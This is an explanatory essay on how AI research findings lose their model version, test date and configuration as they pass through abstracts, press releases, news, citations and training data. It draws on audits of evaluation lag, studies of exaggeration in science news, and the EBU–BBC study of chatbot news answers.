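# How research findings about AI get distorted on their way into secondary literature and training data

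## What happens to an AI research finding after it is written up?

Much research on artificial intelligence (AI) consists of tests. A researcher gives an AI system a task, records how well it does, and publishes the result in a paper. The system is now usually a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most people who form a view of the result never open the paper. They learn about the result from an abstract, a news story, a social media post, a later paper's review of earlier work, or a chatbot's answer. Language models learn about AI from the same texts.

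A finding is what researchers observed in a study, together with the conditions under which they observed it. Secondary literature is any text that reports a finding but is not the study's original write-up. Every retelling leaves something out, usually without harm. A change is a distortion if it would lead a reader to a different conclusion. Omitting which model the researchers tested very often has this effect, while omitting the make of chip it ran on seldom does.

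### The parts of a finding

Suppose a study reports that a language model answered 70% of a set of medical questions correctly. The number means little unless the reader knows which model and version was tested, when and in what configuration, what the task was, what the score was compared with, and how uncertain it is.

Developers release large models alongside smaller, cheaper ones, so a result for GPT-4o mini need not hold for the larger GPT-4o, even if both were available on the day of the test. A commercial model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, because the provider has updated the model or the system that runs it. For that reason, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for tests of language models in software engineering, requires the exact version and the date and time of the run.

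The test configuration includes the wording of the prompt, whether the model may reason at length before it answers, whether it has tools such as web search, and what scaffolding it runs in (software that lets it work through a task in many steps). Small losses from these settings multiply. If nine settings each preserve 95% of what a model can do, and act independently, the test captures 0.95⁹ of it, or 63%. At 90% each, it captures 39%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI tests, makes this calculation and then tries to estimate the actual loss on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It starts from 80.8%, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, and arrives at 9.9% after nine downgrades. The 9.9% figure deserves little weight as a measurement, because only three of the nine steps rest on direct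 comparisons on that benchmark, each of those three also swaps in an older model, and the other six are interpolated from other published tests. Still, a score reported without its configuration could fall almost anywhere in a very wide range.

The task matters because a benchmark stands in for something else, as written case descriptions stand in for patients. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which some test sets consist only of questions that a particular earlier model got wrong. That model scores zero on them by construction, and similar models will score badly whatever their general ability. A reader who does not know how the researchers picked the questions will mistake the low score for low skill.

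The test date lets readers place the tested model relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable model publicly available at the time. The date can also affect the results, because many chat models receive a hidden opening text before the user's question, and software often writes today's date into it. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only that date, for six models on four benchmarks. Between two plausible dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of the questions flipped between right and wrong. The overall score typically moved by only about two percentage points, since most flips cancelled out. They also checked 16 published papers that had used models of this kind. None gave the date, although 13 named the graphics processor.

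*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) found larger swings when it ran nine models under every date in a year. The gap between the best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on multiple-choice questions and 7.75 on school mathematics problems, with a maximum of 14.4. The top two models on a well-known benchmark changed places between one date and the next. The gap between the best and worst of several hundred runs is naturally larger than the gap between two random runs, so the two studies disagree less than they appear to. No date helped consistently, so the hidden date is best treated as noise, and a lead of a point or two between models tested on different days is weak evidence that one is better.

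Readers also need a baseline and a margin of error to interpret a score. A score of 70% is poor if doctors get 90% on the same questions, but impressive if they get 60%. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 79%, so a model that answers 75 correctly is not clearly better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, requires a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs behind the score.

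Gringras and Salahshoor include most of these parts in a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI, and propose three items as the minimum for publication: the exact model version, the scope of the claim (frontier models or a cheaper tier) and whether reasoning was on. The test date is not in that minimum, although the checklist's own companion document makes it one of only two compulsory items. They acknowledge the mismatch but have not yet resolved it. The exact model version does at least give the earliest date the test could have been run.

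### The route

An experiment's logs record nearly everything about it. The paper includes only the details the researchers thought belonged in the methods section. The abstract summarizes the paper in a paragraph and is distributed much more widely. arXiv, the preprint server where many AI papers first appear, uses the title and abstract in its listing pages, announcements, news feeds and search, according to its *Submission Guidelines*. It also lets anyone reuse titles and abstracts without conditions, while most of the full papers have restrictions on reuse.

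Next a university may issue a press release, or a company may publish a post about its own model. Journalists write news stories from the release, the abstract or, if they have time, the paper. Other people repost the stories, and aggregators (sites and feeds that republish or summarise papers and news, often automatically) copy them too. Later researchers cite the paper, usually in one sentence. Chatbots summarise any of these texts on request. Developers collect all these texts to train new models, which then answer questions about AI.

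In practice, findings can skip stages or return to earlier ones. A citing author may have read only the abstract, an aggregator may pick up a paper before any journalist does, and a chatbot's answer may be posted on a website and then collected into the next training corpus.

### How text reaches a model's answer

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of making a language model. The model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous quantity of text, and in doing so learns both the language and much of what the text asserts. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its training data as a mix of public online information, public and private datasets, user data and synthetic data, which is text written by other models (Anthropic, 2026). A training corpus can therefore contain retellings of a finding written by models as well as by people.

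The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7 and August 2025 for Opus 4.6, with a caution that the models may know nothing of later events. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but its knowledge is reliable only up to January 2025. The cutoff also limits what a model can learn about itself. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026 and came out in July 2026, so published tests of it came too late for its training data, and what it learned about AI concerns earlier models.

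Retrieval gets around a model's training cutoff by fetching documents when someone asks a question, so that the model can answer from them. To measure only what a model learned in training, testers have to switch retrieval off, as Anthropic did when it asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 factual questions on 41 subjects. Retrieval makes newer text available, but it does not guarantee the fullest version. Experts who tested Claude Opus 5.5 on biology for Anthropic found that it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts.

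### Six kinds of change

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) compares sentences from papers with their retellings in news or tweets, and sorts the changes into four categories.

- Causality is the type of relation that a sentence asserts between two things. It changes when a correlation becomes a cause.
- Certainty is the confidence with which the sentence asserts it. Hedges can attach to a quantity ("approximately 50%"), to the extent of an effect ("mainly observed for") or to its likelihood ("possibly associated with"), and a retelling can drop or add any of them.
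- Generality is the range of cases covered. A result about older people with type 2 diabetes becomes a result about everyone with diabetes.
- Sensationalism is wording that aims at an emotional reaction, through urgency, exaggeration or slang.

Wührl and colleagues give an example from psychology. A paper found that fathers' conversations with adolescents about weight were correlated with dieting and unhealthy ways of controlling weight. The retelling said that parents' conversations with kids about weight "could" lead to eating disorders. This made the claim more causal and more general, but also less certain, since the paper had stated its correlation firmly. A single sentence can therefore overstate a finding in one respect and understate it in another. Wührl and colleagues count any change of label as misreporting, which is a stricter test than asking whether a reader would draw a different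 conclusion.

Loss of date and loss of test configuration are two more kinds of change that affect AI findings. They are separate from changes in generality because a sentence can name a specific model and still leave out when and how it was tested. For example, "GPT-4 cannot do this" omits that the test took place in 2023 and that the model had no tools. A missing year matters less in most fields, since fathers and adolescents will be much the same in 18 months, while the frontier model will have changed several times.

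### Overclaiming and underclaiming

Overclaiming means saying that AI systems can do more than the evidence shows, and underclaiming means saying that they can do less. Bowman coined the second term for scholarly claims that make the best current systems look much weaker than they are. He notes that researchers generally overclaim about their own methods, but often underclaim about other people's. His example of overclaiming is a prominent 2018 paper that announced human parity in machine translation, though its results fell well short of what an ordinary reader would take that to mean. In his account, underclaiming often starts with a valid negative result on a weak or old model, which later writers cite as a limit of current models.

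He thinks overclaiming and underclaiming both do damage. Overclaiming encourages people to deploy systems recklessly where errors hurt someone. Underclaiming makes researchers lose credibility with anyone who can see that the system works, even when they warn that it is biased. It also leaves society badly prepared for more capable systems.

Leaving out the configuration can make a failure understate what AI can do or a success overstate it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 80.8% at its highest reasoning setting. If that is reported as "AI fixes four out of five software bugs", a customer with a cheap model and no scaffolding will expect far too much.

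### An invented study, stage by stage

Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate the problem with an invented study. In it, researchers in 2026 test GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on clinical diagnosis. They use plain prompts without worked examples and allow no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract sentence and news headline in the table below also come from Gringras and Salahshoor. The other wordings in the table are also invented, and show the remaining steps.

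| Stage | What a reader finds there | What has gone missing |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | GPT-4o mini, plain prompts, no reasoning, tools or web search, on a known day | Nothing |
| Paper | A poor score, with no exact model version and no description of the test software | Version and part of the configuration, probably for good |
| Abstract | "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" | The model's name and the rest of the configuration; one model has become all language models |
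| Press release | "Chatbots unsafe for diagnosing patients, researchers warn" | The task, since test cases have become patients; the tone is now alarming |
| News | "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" | The restriction to language models |
| Reposts and aggregators | The headline alone, under the date of the repost | The date of the study |
| Citing paper | "AI remains unable to diagnose patients", with a reference | The past tense; an old result now describes the present |
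| Machine summary | "Several sources agree that AI cannot diagnose patients" | The fact that all the sources go back to one study; certainty has risen |
| Training corpus | Many copies of the headline, few or none of the methods section | Any sense of which version is closest to the experiment |
| A model's answer | "AI is not yet capable of clinical diagnosis" | The source |

Nobody in this example needs to have lied. Gringras and Salahshoor grant that the imaginary authors reported what they found, and that a clinician who reads the abstract could reasonably conclude that language models cannot diagnose. Most of the distortion happens before the journalist gets involved. The abstract has already left out which model was tested, and a conscientious journalist who goes back to the paper still won't find the exact version.

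Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three kinds of lag that a study's headline doesn't show. Temporal lag is the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the model that was at the frontier on the day of the test. Tier lag arises when researchers test a small model although a more capable model from the same family is available. Configuration underspecification is the failure to report settings such as reasoning and tools. A reader could in principle correct for the first two with only the model's name and the date of the test, but correcting for the third requires the researchers' records.

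The imaginary study shows only that GPT-4o mini, without reasoning, tools or web search, did badly on this set of cases in 2026. It did not test whether a stronger model would do better, so the headline could still be true. Gringras and Salahshoor do not claim that a frontier model with reasoning and tools would have passed the test, and "AI succeeds at clinical diagnosis" would have no better support than the original headline.

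## Do AI papers claim more than they tested?

Gringras and Salahshoor audited the literature to find out how often real papers resemble the invented study of GPT-4o mini. For each paper, they checked how far the tested model was behind the best one available at the time, which settings the paper reported, and whether the abstract drew a conclusion about that model or about "AI".

The study searched OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 records. It kept the 18,574 papers that tested at least one named language model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. About a third of these are in medicine. Others cover law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and many fit none of these fields.

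The language model DeepSeek V4 Flash selected the papers and filled in a form about each one from its title and abstract. It also processed the full text of 4,766 papers, about a quarter of the total. Human readers checked only a sample of this work.

### How far behind is the typical paper?

The audit compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. The index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number per model by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and only differences between models are meaningful. A paper's gap is the score of the best publicly available model on the day of the test minus the score of the best model tested in the paper.

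The median gap is 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers whose main model has a score. That is about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Gringras and Salahshoor put it at 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, which are a major version and a product tier apart. About one in six papers tested the frontier model itself, while a quarter tested a model at least 16.7 points behind it. Researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4 most often in 2025 and early 2026.

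The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. The frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so the models in papers were also improving, at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The gap's growth was far from steady, with a median of 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for 2024 and 14.01 for 2025 onwards. The 2023 figure is exactly the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which shows how much a few popular models affect the results.

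The size of the gap also depends heavily on two guesses, about when tests took place and which models they used. Only 18.4% of the full texts state the test date. For all other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assume that the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. In 1,897 papers, the only name given for the main model is "ChatGPT", which has covered many different models. The audit counts it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023, even if the paper came out in 2025.

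| Assumption | Median gap (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis: test 180 days before publication, "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.45 |
| Test on the day of publication | 14.84 |
| Test a year before publication | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated test date and a scored model | 3.52 |
| No papers that mention "ChatGPT" without a version | 7.49 |
| "ChatGPT" means the best model that ChatGPT offered at the time | 2.21 |

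The 3.52 figure requires the least guesswork about dates, but it doesn't come from a random sample of papers. Authors who record their test dates may also take more care to test a recent model. Papers with an accessible full text also tend to be from 2023 and 2024, and the gap was small in 2024. The 180 days may also be too short.

Assuming that "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo clearly errs toward underrating the model tested. Of the 1,897 papers, 189 identified the model in their full text. It was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo in 119 of them, equivalent in 70 and never worse. Correcting those 189 papers alone doesn't change the overall median, but most of the papers remain uncorrected.

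The human checks also fell short of the plan Gringras and Salahshoor had registered in advance, in which they promised to stop and revise if two human coders disagreed too often. The coders' agreement on which model was a paper's main one was 0.68 out of a perfect 1, below the promised minimum of 0.80. Gringras and Salahshoor continued because the check they had run, on an easier question, gave 0.90. The low agreement probably did not inflate the gap. When they used the humans' choice of main model for the hand-coded papers, the median gap was 12.63, higher than under their own rule.

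The median paper was behind the frontier under every assumption tested, and the gap grew under every assumed delay, by 1.8 to 6.0 points a year. The size of the gap is much less certain, so any citation of the 10.45 figure should also include the 3.52 figure. The lower figure is less than half the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5.

### Cheaper siblings and missing settings

The ECI gap reflects both the tested model's age and its tier. To isolate tier, Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers for which a better model from the same family was already available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. In these 4,014 papers, the better model scored a median of 12.63 points higher.

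That median distance depends heavily on the selection rule, one release date and the capability scale. The rule includes only papers that tested a model with a better sibling, so the distance could not have been zero or below. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which qualifies only because the data put their releases exactly 90 days apart. With OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4, which is one day earlier, the pair no longer qualifies and the median falls to 8.54, and on another capability scale, the Artificial Analysis index, it is zero. Researchers do often test the weaker sibling, but the audit doesn't establish how much less capable it typically is.

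The results on unreported settings are firmer because they don't depend on a capability scale or guesses about dates. Among 524 full texts on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% report whether reasoning was on. In abstracts, the share is 2.2%. Most full texts (71.9%) describe the prompting strategy, but when the model could use tools, only 5.6% report whether it had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 reported every setting that applied to their model, and none of the 705 papers on education did. The share of papers reporting every applicable setting rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

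When a paper does not report whether reasoning was turned on, readers cannot tell. The authors may have turned it on and not mentioned it, so the omission does not show that they tested the model badly. The VERSIO-AI checklist includes reasoning mode in its minimum set because, according to Gringras and Salahshoor, most papers since 2024 leave it out.

### Conclusions about "AI"

A class-level claim generalizes from tests of particular models to "AI" or "language models" as a whole, as in "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning." Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts make such a claim, with a 95% interval of 47.3% to 57.9%.

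The estimate that about half of abstracts are class-level is a corrected figure. DeepSeek's model labelled a little over 40% of them as class-level, but a comparison with 231 papers that people had also labelled showed that it missed about a quarter of the real cases and rarely applied the label wrongly. Correcting for these errors raised the estimate. The corrected share depends somewhat on whose labels are the standard, and is 50.2% with one coder's and 58.6% with the other's. A language model settled the coders' disagreements by applying the coding rules.

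Class-level claims also seem to be getting more common. In the human-labelled papers, the share rose from 42.4% in 2022–2024 to 59.9% in 2025–2026, so the trend does not depend on the machine's labels. Over the same years, developers added reasoning modes, tools and cheaper tiers, and any one model became less representative of the rest.

Some class-level claims are reasonable. If a dozen frontier models from several companies all fail a task, "language models fail at this" is a decent summary, but the audit gives an abstract that says this the same label as one that generalizes from a single old model. A stricter measure counts only papers with three faults: a model at least 12 points behind the frontier, an important setting left out, and a class-level conclusion with no human comparison. In fields where one would expect a human comparison, 8.9% of papers had all three. A looser version,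 which requires only the general conclusion or the missing comparison, gives 36.8%.

Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions would test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, but the data did not support this. Papers with negative conclusions tested models 0.29 points closer to the frontier, and the 95% interval (0.79 closer to 0.20 further) includes zero. Papers from 2024 and papers in journals did show the predicted pattern, but they analyzed 14 subsets without correcting for multiple comparisons, and papers on arXiv showed the opposite.

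Optimistic papers lag behind the newest models as much as pessimistic ones, but the consequences differ. A better model will probably pass a test that an old one passed, so an optimistic paper at worst understates what AI can do. But we can infer little about newer models from an old model's failure, and "AI cannot do this" may already be false. PulseAugur's *AI research lags frontier models, misrepresenting capabilities, study finds*, a machine-written summary of an earlier version of the audit, got the direction of the error wrong when it warned that the lag could misinform policy by "overstating current capabilities".

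As with the invented study, the audit cannot show that any particular conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor reran none of the tests. They note that a conclusion can still be correct even if the models tested were behind the frontier.

### The same lag in medicine

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measured the lag in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, for January 2023 to June 2026. To find model names, they searched titles and abstracts using fixed patterns, not a language model. They defined evaluation lag as the time between the release of the newest model a study names and the study's publication, and could calculate it for 5,775 records.

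The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026. Some of that rise was inevitable, because ChatGPT had been out for only a few months in early 2023 and no study of it could have lagged by much. If every researcher kept testing the same discontinued model, the lag would grow by one quarter every quarter.

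To allow for this, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated how the lag would have grown if each model family's share of medical papers had stayed at its 2023 level and only the lag within each family had changed. In this scenario, the lag grows by 0.753 quarters per quarter, rather than a full quarter, because some families kept getting new releases. It reaches 10.92 quarters by mid-2026. The actual lag grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so the switch to newer models offset 1 − 0.329/0.753, or about 56%, of the growth that would otherwise have occurred (95% interval 50% to 65%).

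Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies, were among the furthest behind. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that this reflects the choice of model, not the time trials take. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

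Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data probably cannot separate the two explanations. They calculate lag as if each paper used the newest release, as of the publication date, of the model family it names. So a two-year trial and a two-week preprint that both name GPT-4 and appear in the same quarter get the same lag, even if the trial used an older version. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 when it was current will name a discontinued family by the time it is published. Slow research could therefore produce the pattern they attribute to choice. They caution that the comparison rests on only 22 trials of families still in development.

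The name "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous here. It shares a category with GPT-3.5, whose 2,070 records have a median lag of eight quarters, but some of those studies may have used a later model that was also called ChatGPT. Trials are especially prone to this error because only half of those that name a model specify the version in the title or abstract, versus 83% of studies that compare models.

Despite these problems, the study supports the audit by Gringras and Salahshoor. It also finds a widening lag, using a different database, measure and way of reading papers.

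### Why do researchers test old models?

Much of the lag comes from the time it takes to run a study, write it up and get it through peer review. Findings can therefore be partly out of date when they appear, as Axios noted in *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026). Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of the journal *NEJM AI*, whose first issue came out in January 2024 with manuscripts submitted in early 2023, when GPT-4 was new. In their audit, the median gap is 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for arXiv papers. This is consistent with review causing delay, but the two groups also differ in field and authors, so the audit cannot isolate the effect of review.

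Money probably matters too. Developers charge for each use of their best models, and a test with thousands of questions, long reasoning and repeated runs can become expensive. Researchers who can't afford this may use a free or cheap version instead, though neither study estimates how often this happens. A cheap model can be the right one to test if it is the one patients or students use, but it is still a mistake to write the conclusion as if it applied to every model.

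Reproducibility is also a reason to stay with an older model, because a researcher who switches models halfway through a project can no longer compare the new results with the old ones. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) followed 62 models through more than 108,000 citing papers to study how long scientists keep using a model as a research tool, for instance to classify documents. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its use stays above half of its peak, and found that each later release year was associated with a 23% shorter lifespan. When a provider withdraws a model, the research software built on it breaks, and the replacement may give answers that aren't comparable with the earlier ones. An older model with downloadable weights can therefore be the more responsible choice for a study that others should be able to repeat.

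### Bold claims about new methods

Lag mostly makes AI look weaker than it is. But as Bowman observed, researchers are tempted to overstate how well their own methods work.

A common form of this is the claim to be "state of the art", meaning better than every earlier method. Oh (2026), in *Position*, found the phrase in a large share of abstracts at major AI conferences, often more than 30%. That count includes abstracts that merely mention the phrase, so it is an upper limit on the claims. Oh then asked how much a top average score really shows. For ten public benchmarks he took up to 20 of the best models and compared them in pairs. In each pair, the model with the better average had to pass three tests:

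- its lead had to be more than trivial compared with how much the lead varied from task to task;
- it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks;
- its lead had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the pairs, the leader failed at least one test. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where researchers are most likely to claim a record. A higher average is therefore weak evidence that one model is uniformly better than another. These comparisons come from leaderboards, not from claims in individual papers, so they do not show that half of all "state of the art" claims are unfounded.

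Researchers often don't test whether one model's lead over another could be due to chance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) systematically reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*. The review's main concern is construct validity, or whether a score is evidence for the ability that people take it to measure. A model can do well on a set of mathematics problems without being good at mathematical reasoning in general. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers normally treat the two as the same. De Wynter's *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research* (2024) found a rise in claims, made without any human evaluation, that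 language models can reason.

A paper can also overstate its findings through its choice of verb. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present a tool that compares claims in a paper's abstract and introduction with the evidence in its body. They trained and tested it on 10,641 claims from 872 machine-learning papers. Eight language models had scored these claims from 0 (well supported) to 1 (clearly overstated). In one demonstration, they kept the evidence fixed and rewrote the claim. A version with "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof. A version that began "Our observations suggest" and described one of several effects scored 0.1. The scores agreed fairly well with those of two human experts, who rated only 30 claims, so the tool is better at flagging sentences for a person to check than at measuring how much the field exaggerates.

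There is better evidence on whether the tone of abstracts has changed. A bold abstract may simply describe a strong result, so Qiu, Chen and Li (2025) held the results constant in *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style*. They took 8,485 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. For each paper, a language model wrote 30 new abstracts from the same methods and results, in styles ranging from very cautious to visionary. A second model judged whether the real abstract made stronger claims than each of the 30. Human judges with computer science degrees agreed with the second model's judgments in 88% of the comparisons they checked.

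By this measure, abstracts became slightly more modest between 2018 and 2022, then much bolder after 2023. Qiu and colleagues attribute most of the increase to AI writing tools. They estimate that language models wrote 20.9% of the text in the boldest tenth of recent abstracts and 9.0% in the most cautious tenth. They also found it hard to get a language model to write a cautious abstract. These findings make their explanation plausible, but authors who prefer bold prose may also be more likely to use writing tools. Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract and introduction that the tools "largely" drove the rise, but they end their analysis with the weaker conclusion that the data fit this explanation better than a separate change in authors' behaviour.

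Papers with bolder abstracts did not get better marks from peer reviewers, who had the whole paper, but they did get more attention afterwards. Boldness scores ranged from about −4.7 to 4.5. Among papers with similar review scores in the same subfield and year, each extra point of boldness was associated with about 24 more citations and three more mentions in news outlets and blogs.

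## What do press releases and news reports change?

Wührl and colleagues also measured how often retellings change a finding. They used about 800 pairs of sentences, each with one sentence from a paper in medicine, psychology, biology or computer science and one from a science news story or tweet. Crowdworkers with a degree in the field or a related one labelled the sentences for causality and certainty, judged which sentence in each pair was more general, and picked out the most and least sensational sentences.

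The causal relation differed in 54% of the pairs and the level of certainty in 60%. About half of the retellings were more general than the paper. The first two figures count changes in either direction, so Wührl and colleagues also give separate rates for the changes most likely to mislead. The computer science column and the last column combine news and tweets.

| Change from paper to retelling | Science news | Tweets | Computer science | Other three fields |
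|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correlation, or no relation, becomes a cause | 14.2% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 10.9–14.1% |
| More certain | 33.0% | 32.9% | 43.5% | 29.1–31.9% |
| More general | 42.5% | 67.4% | 42.9% | 50.2–58.8% |
| Less general | 28.5% | 16.5% | 30.4% | 18.7–25.6% |
| Clearly more sensational | 39.6% | 50.6% | 39.9% | 40.1–49.8% |

Retellings of computer science papers raised the certainty of findings more often than retellings in other fields, but generalised them less often. Perhaps the papers had already generalised, leaving journalists less room to do so. The sample has only 168 computer science pairs, though the difference in certainty is probably too large to be due to chance. Computer science is also much broader than AI, and the pairs come from a dataset published in 2022, so they are weak evidence about coverage of today's chatbots.

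A bigger problem is that the crowdworkers often disagreed. Their agreement on causality, certainty and generality was about 0.2, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With labels this unreliable, two sentences that mean the same thing will often be labeled differently. Wührl and colleagues combined several people's labels, which helps, but the 54% and 60% figures are probably still too high. The balance between increases and decreases is more informative, because random errors should go in both directions. Tweets were more general than the paper four times as often as they were less general, which is hard to explain as noise. Certainty rose in about 33% of pairs and so fell in roughly 27%, a small difference.

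Wührl and colleagues then trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on 35,150 pairs from news and 72,032 from Twitter. The classifiers, which are only moderately accurate, labeled the vast majority of news reports as keeping the paper's causal relation. Tweets changed it more often, and most of them raised the certainty.

Whether journalists overstate certainty also depends on which part of the paper their stories are compared with. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used classifiers on 1.1 million pairs and found that journalists tend to make findings from abstracts weaker and less certain, but that they overstate findings discussed in the limitations section. Since authors often put their boldest wording in the abstract, a news story can be more cautious than the abstract and still bolder than the paper as a whole.

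### Where does exaggeration begin?

This kind of comparison comes from research on health news. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) collected 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, along with the original papers and 668 news stories. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice to readers, stronger causal claims from correlational studies, and conclusions about humans from studies of animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale that ranks "associated with" below "might increase", and "might increase" below "increases". Their coders had an agreement score of 0.88, far higher than the crowdworkers' score.

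Many of the press releases already went further than the papers.

| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that exaggerate | News that exaggerates, if the release does | News that exaggerates, if the release does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusions about humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Journalists added some exaggeration, but most of the exaggeration Sumner and colleagues found in the news was already in the press releases. Scientists usually help draft these releases and approve them, so Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mainly responsible. But the data are correlational. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate, and a press officer and a journalist could then make the same mistake independently.

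Sumner and colleagues also used the paper as their baseline, so they did not count any exaggeration in the paper itself. They cite a 2012 study of randomised trials by Yavchitz and colleagues that checked the abstracts for spin. Of 41 news stories, only four had spin that was not already in the abstract. In the invented diagnosis study, the distortion also began in the abstract.

Exaggeration did not clearly help a press release get coverage. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the data are also consistent with a gain of up to 22 percentage points, so they are compatible with Qiu and colleagues' finding that AI papers with bolder abstracts get more news mentions. Releases with caveats didn't get less coverage, though few releases had any.

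A story can also mislead by which results it selects, and comparing single sentences will miss this. Smith, Nevarez and Zhu (2020), in *Disseminating Research News in HCI*, interviewed 12 researchers who study how people use computers. All 12 remembered at least one case of the media miscommunicating their work. One had issued a press release with a list of results, and the coverage focused on a minor one, that children want their parents to ask before posting about them. The researcher called this "technically true". Smith and colleagues did not interview the journalists, who may have had a good reason to find this result interesting.

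### How 45% of answers became half of the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test how well chatbots answer questions about the news. According to the full report, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact. They called an issue "significant" if it materially affected that aspect of the answer.

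They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. An answer without any direct link counted as having a significant sourcing issue, even if everything in it was true.

Gemini raised the total considerably. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants, which together averaged about 34%. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers, and it often credited a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster's work. The EBU suspects its prompts may have encouraged this, because they asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's sources where possible. But leaving quotations aside, journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14% of Gemini's answers and in 16% to 20% of the others'.

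The EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the result in its headline as "AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time". The headline changes "had at least one significant issue" to "misrepresent". A missing link is a fault in an answer about the news, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. The headline also leaves out the date, the names of the four products, and the fact that they were free versions. The text below gives separate figures for sourcing and accuracy.

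MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East then ran the headline *AI Chatbots Get Nearly Half of News Content Wrong, Study Finds*. It changed "misrepresent" to "get wrong", which most readers will take to mean factual error. It also turned the 45% into a share of news content, although the journalists had counted answers. If one sentence out of ten in an answer has a misleading source, the whole answer counts toward the 45%, even though the other nine sentences may be fine. The report's 20% figure for accuracy is the closest to what the headline suggests. The article includes that figure but also calls the overall accuracy rate low.

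A headline saying that nearly half of *answers* contained factual errors would have been defensible. The report's tables show some inaccuracy in 48% of answers, including minor inaccuracies that the journalists thought would not materially mislead anyone. That figure measures something different from the 45%, and the two are close only by coincidence.

The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* at least reported the result as a share of answers. Tsimitakis (2025), in *AI Assistants Threaten News Integrity and Public Trust, Major Study Finds*, reduced the study's 14 languages to four. The Sofia Globe's *Study* repeated the press release's main points almost word for word, so it kept the breakdown.

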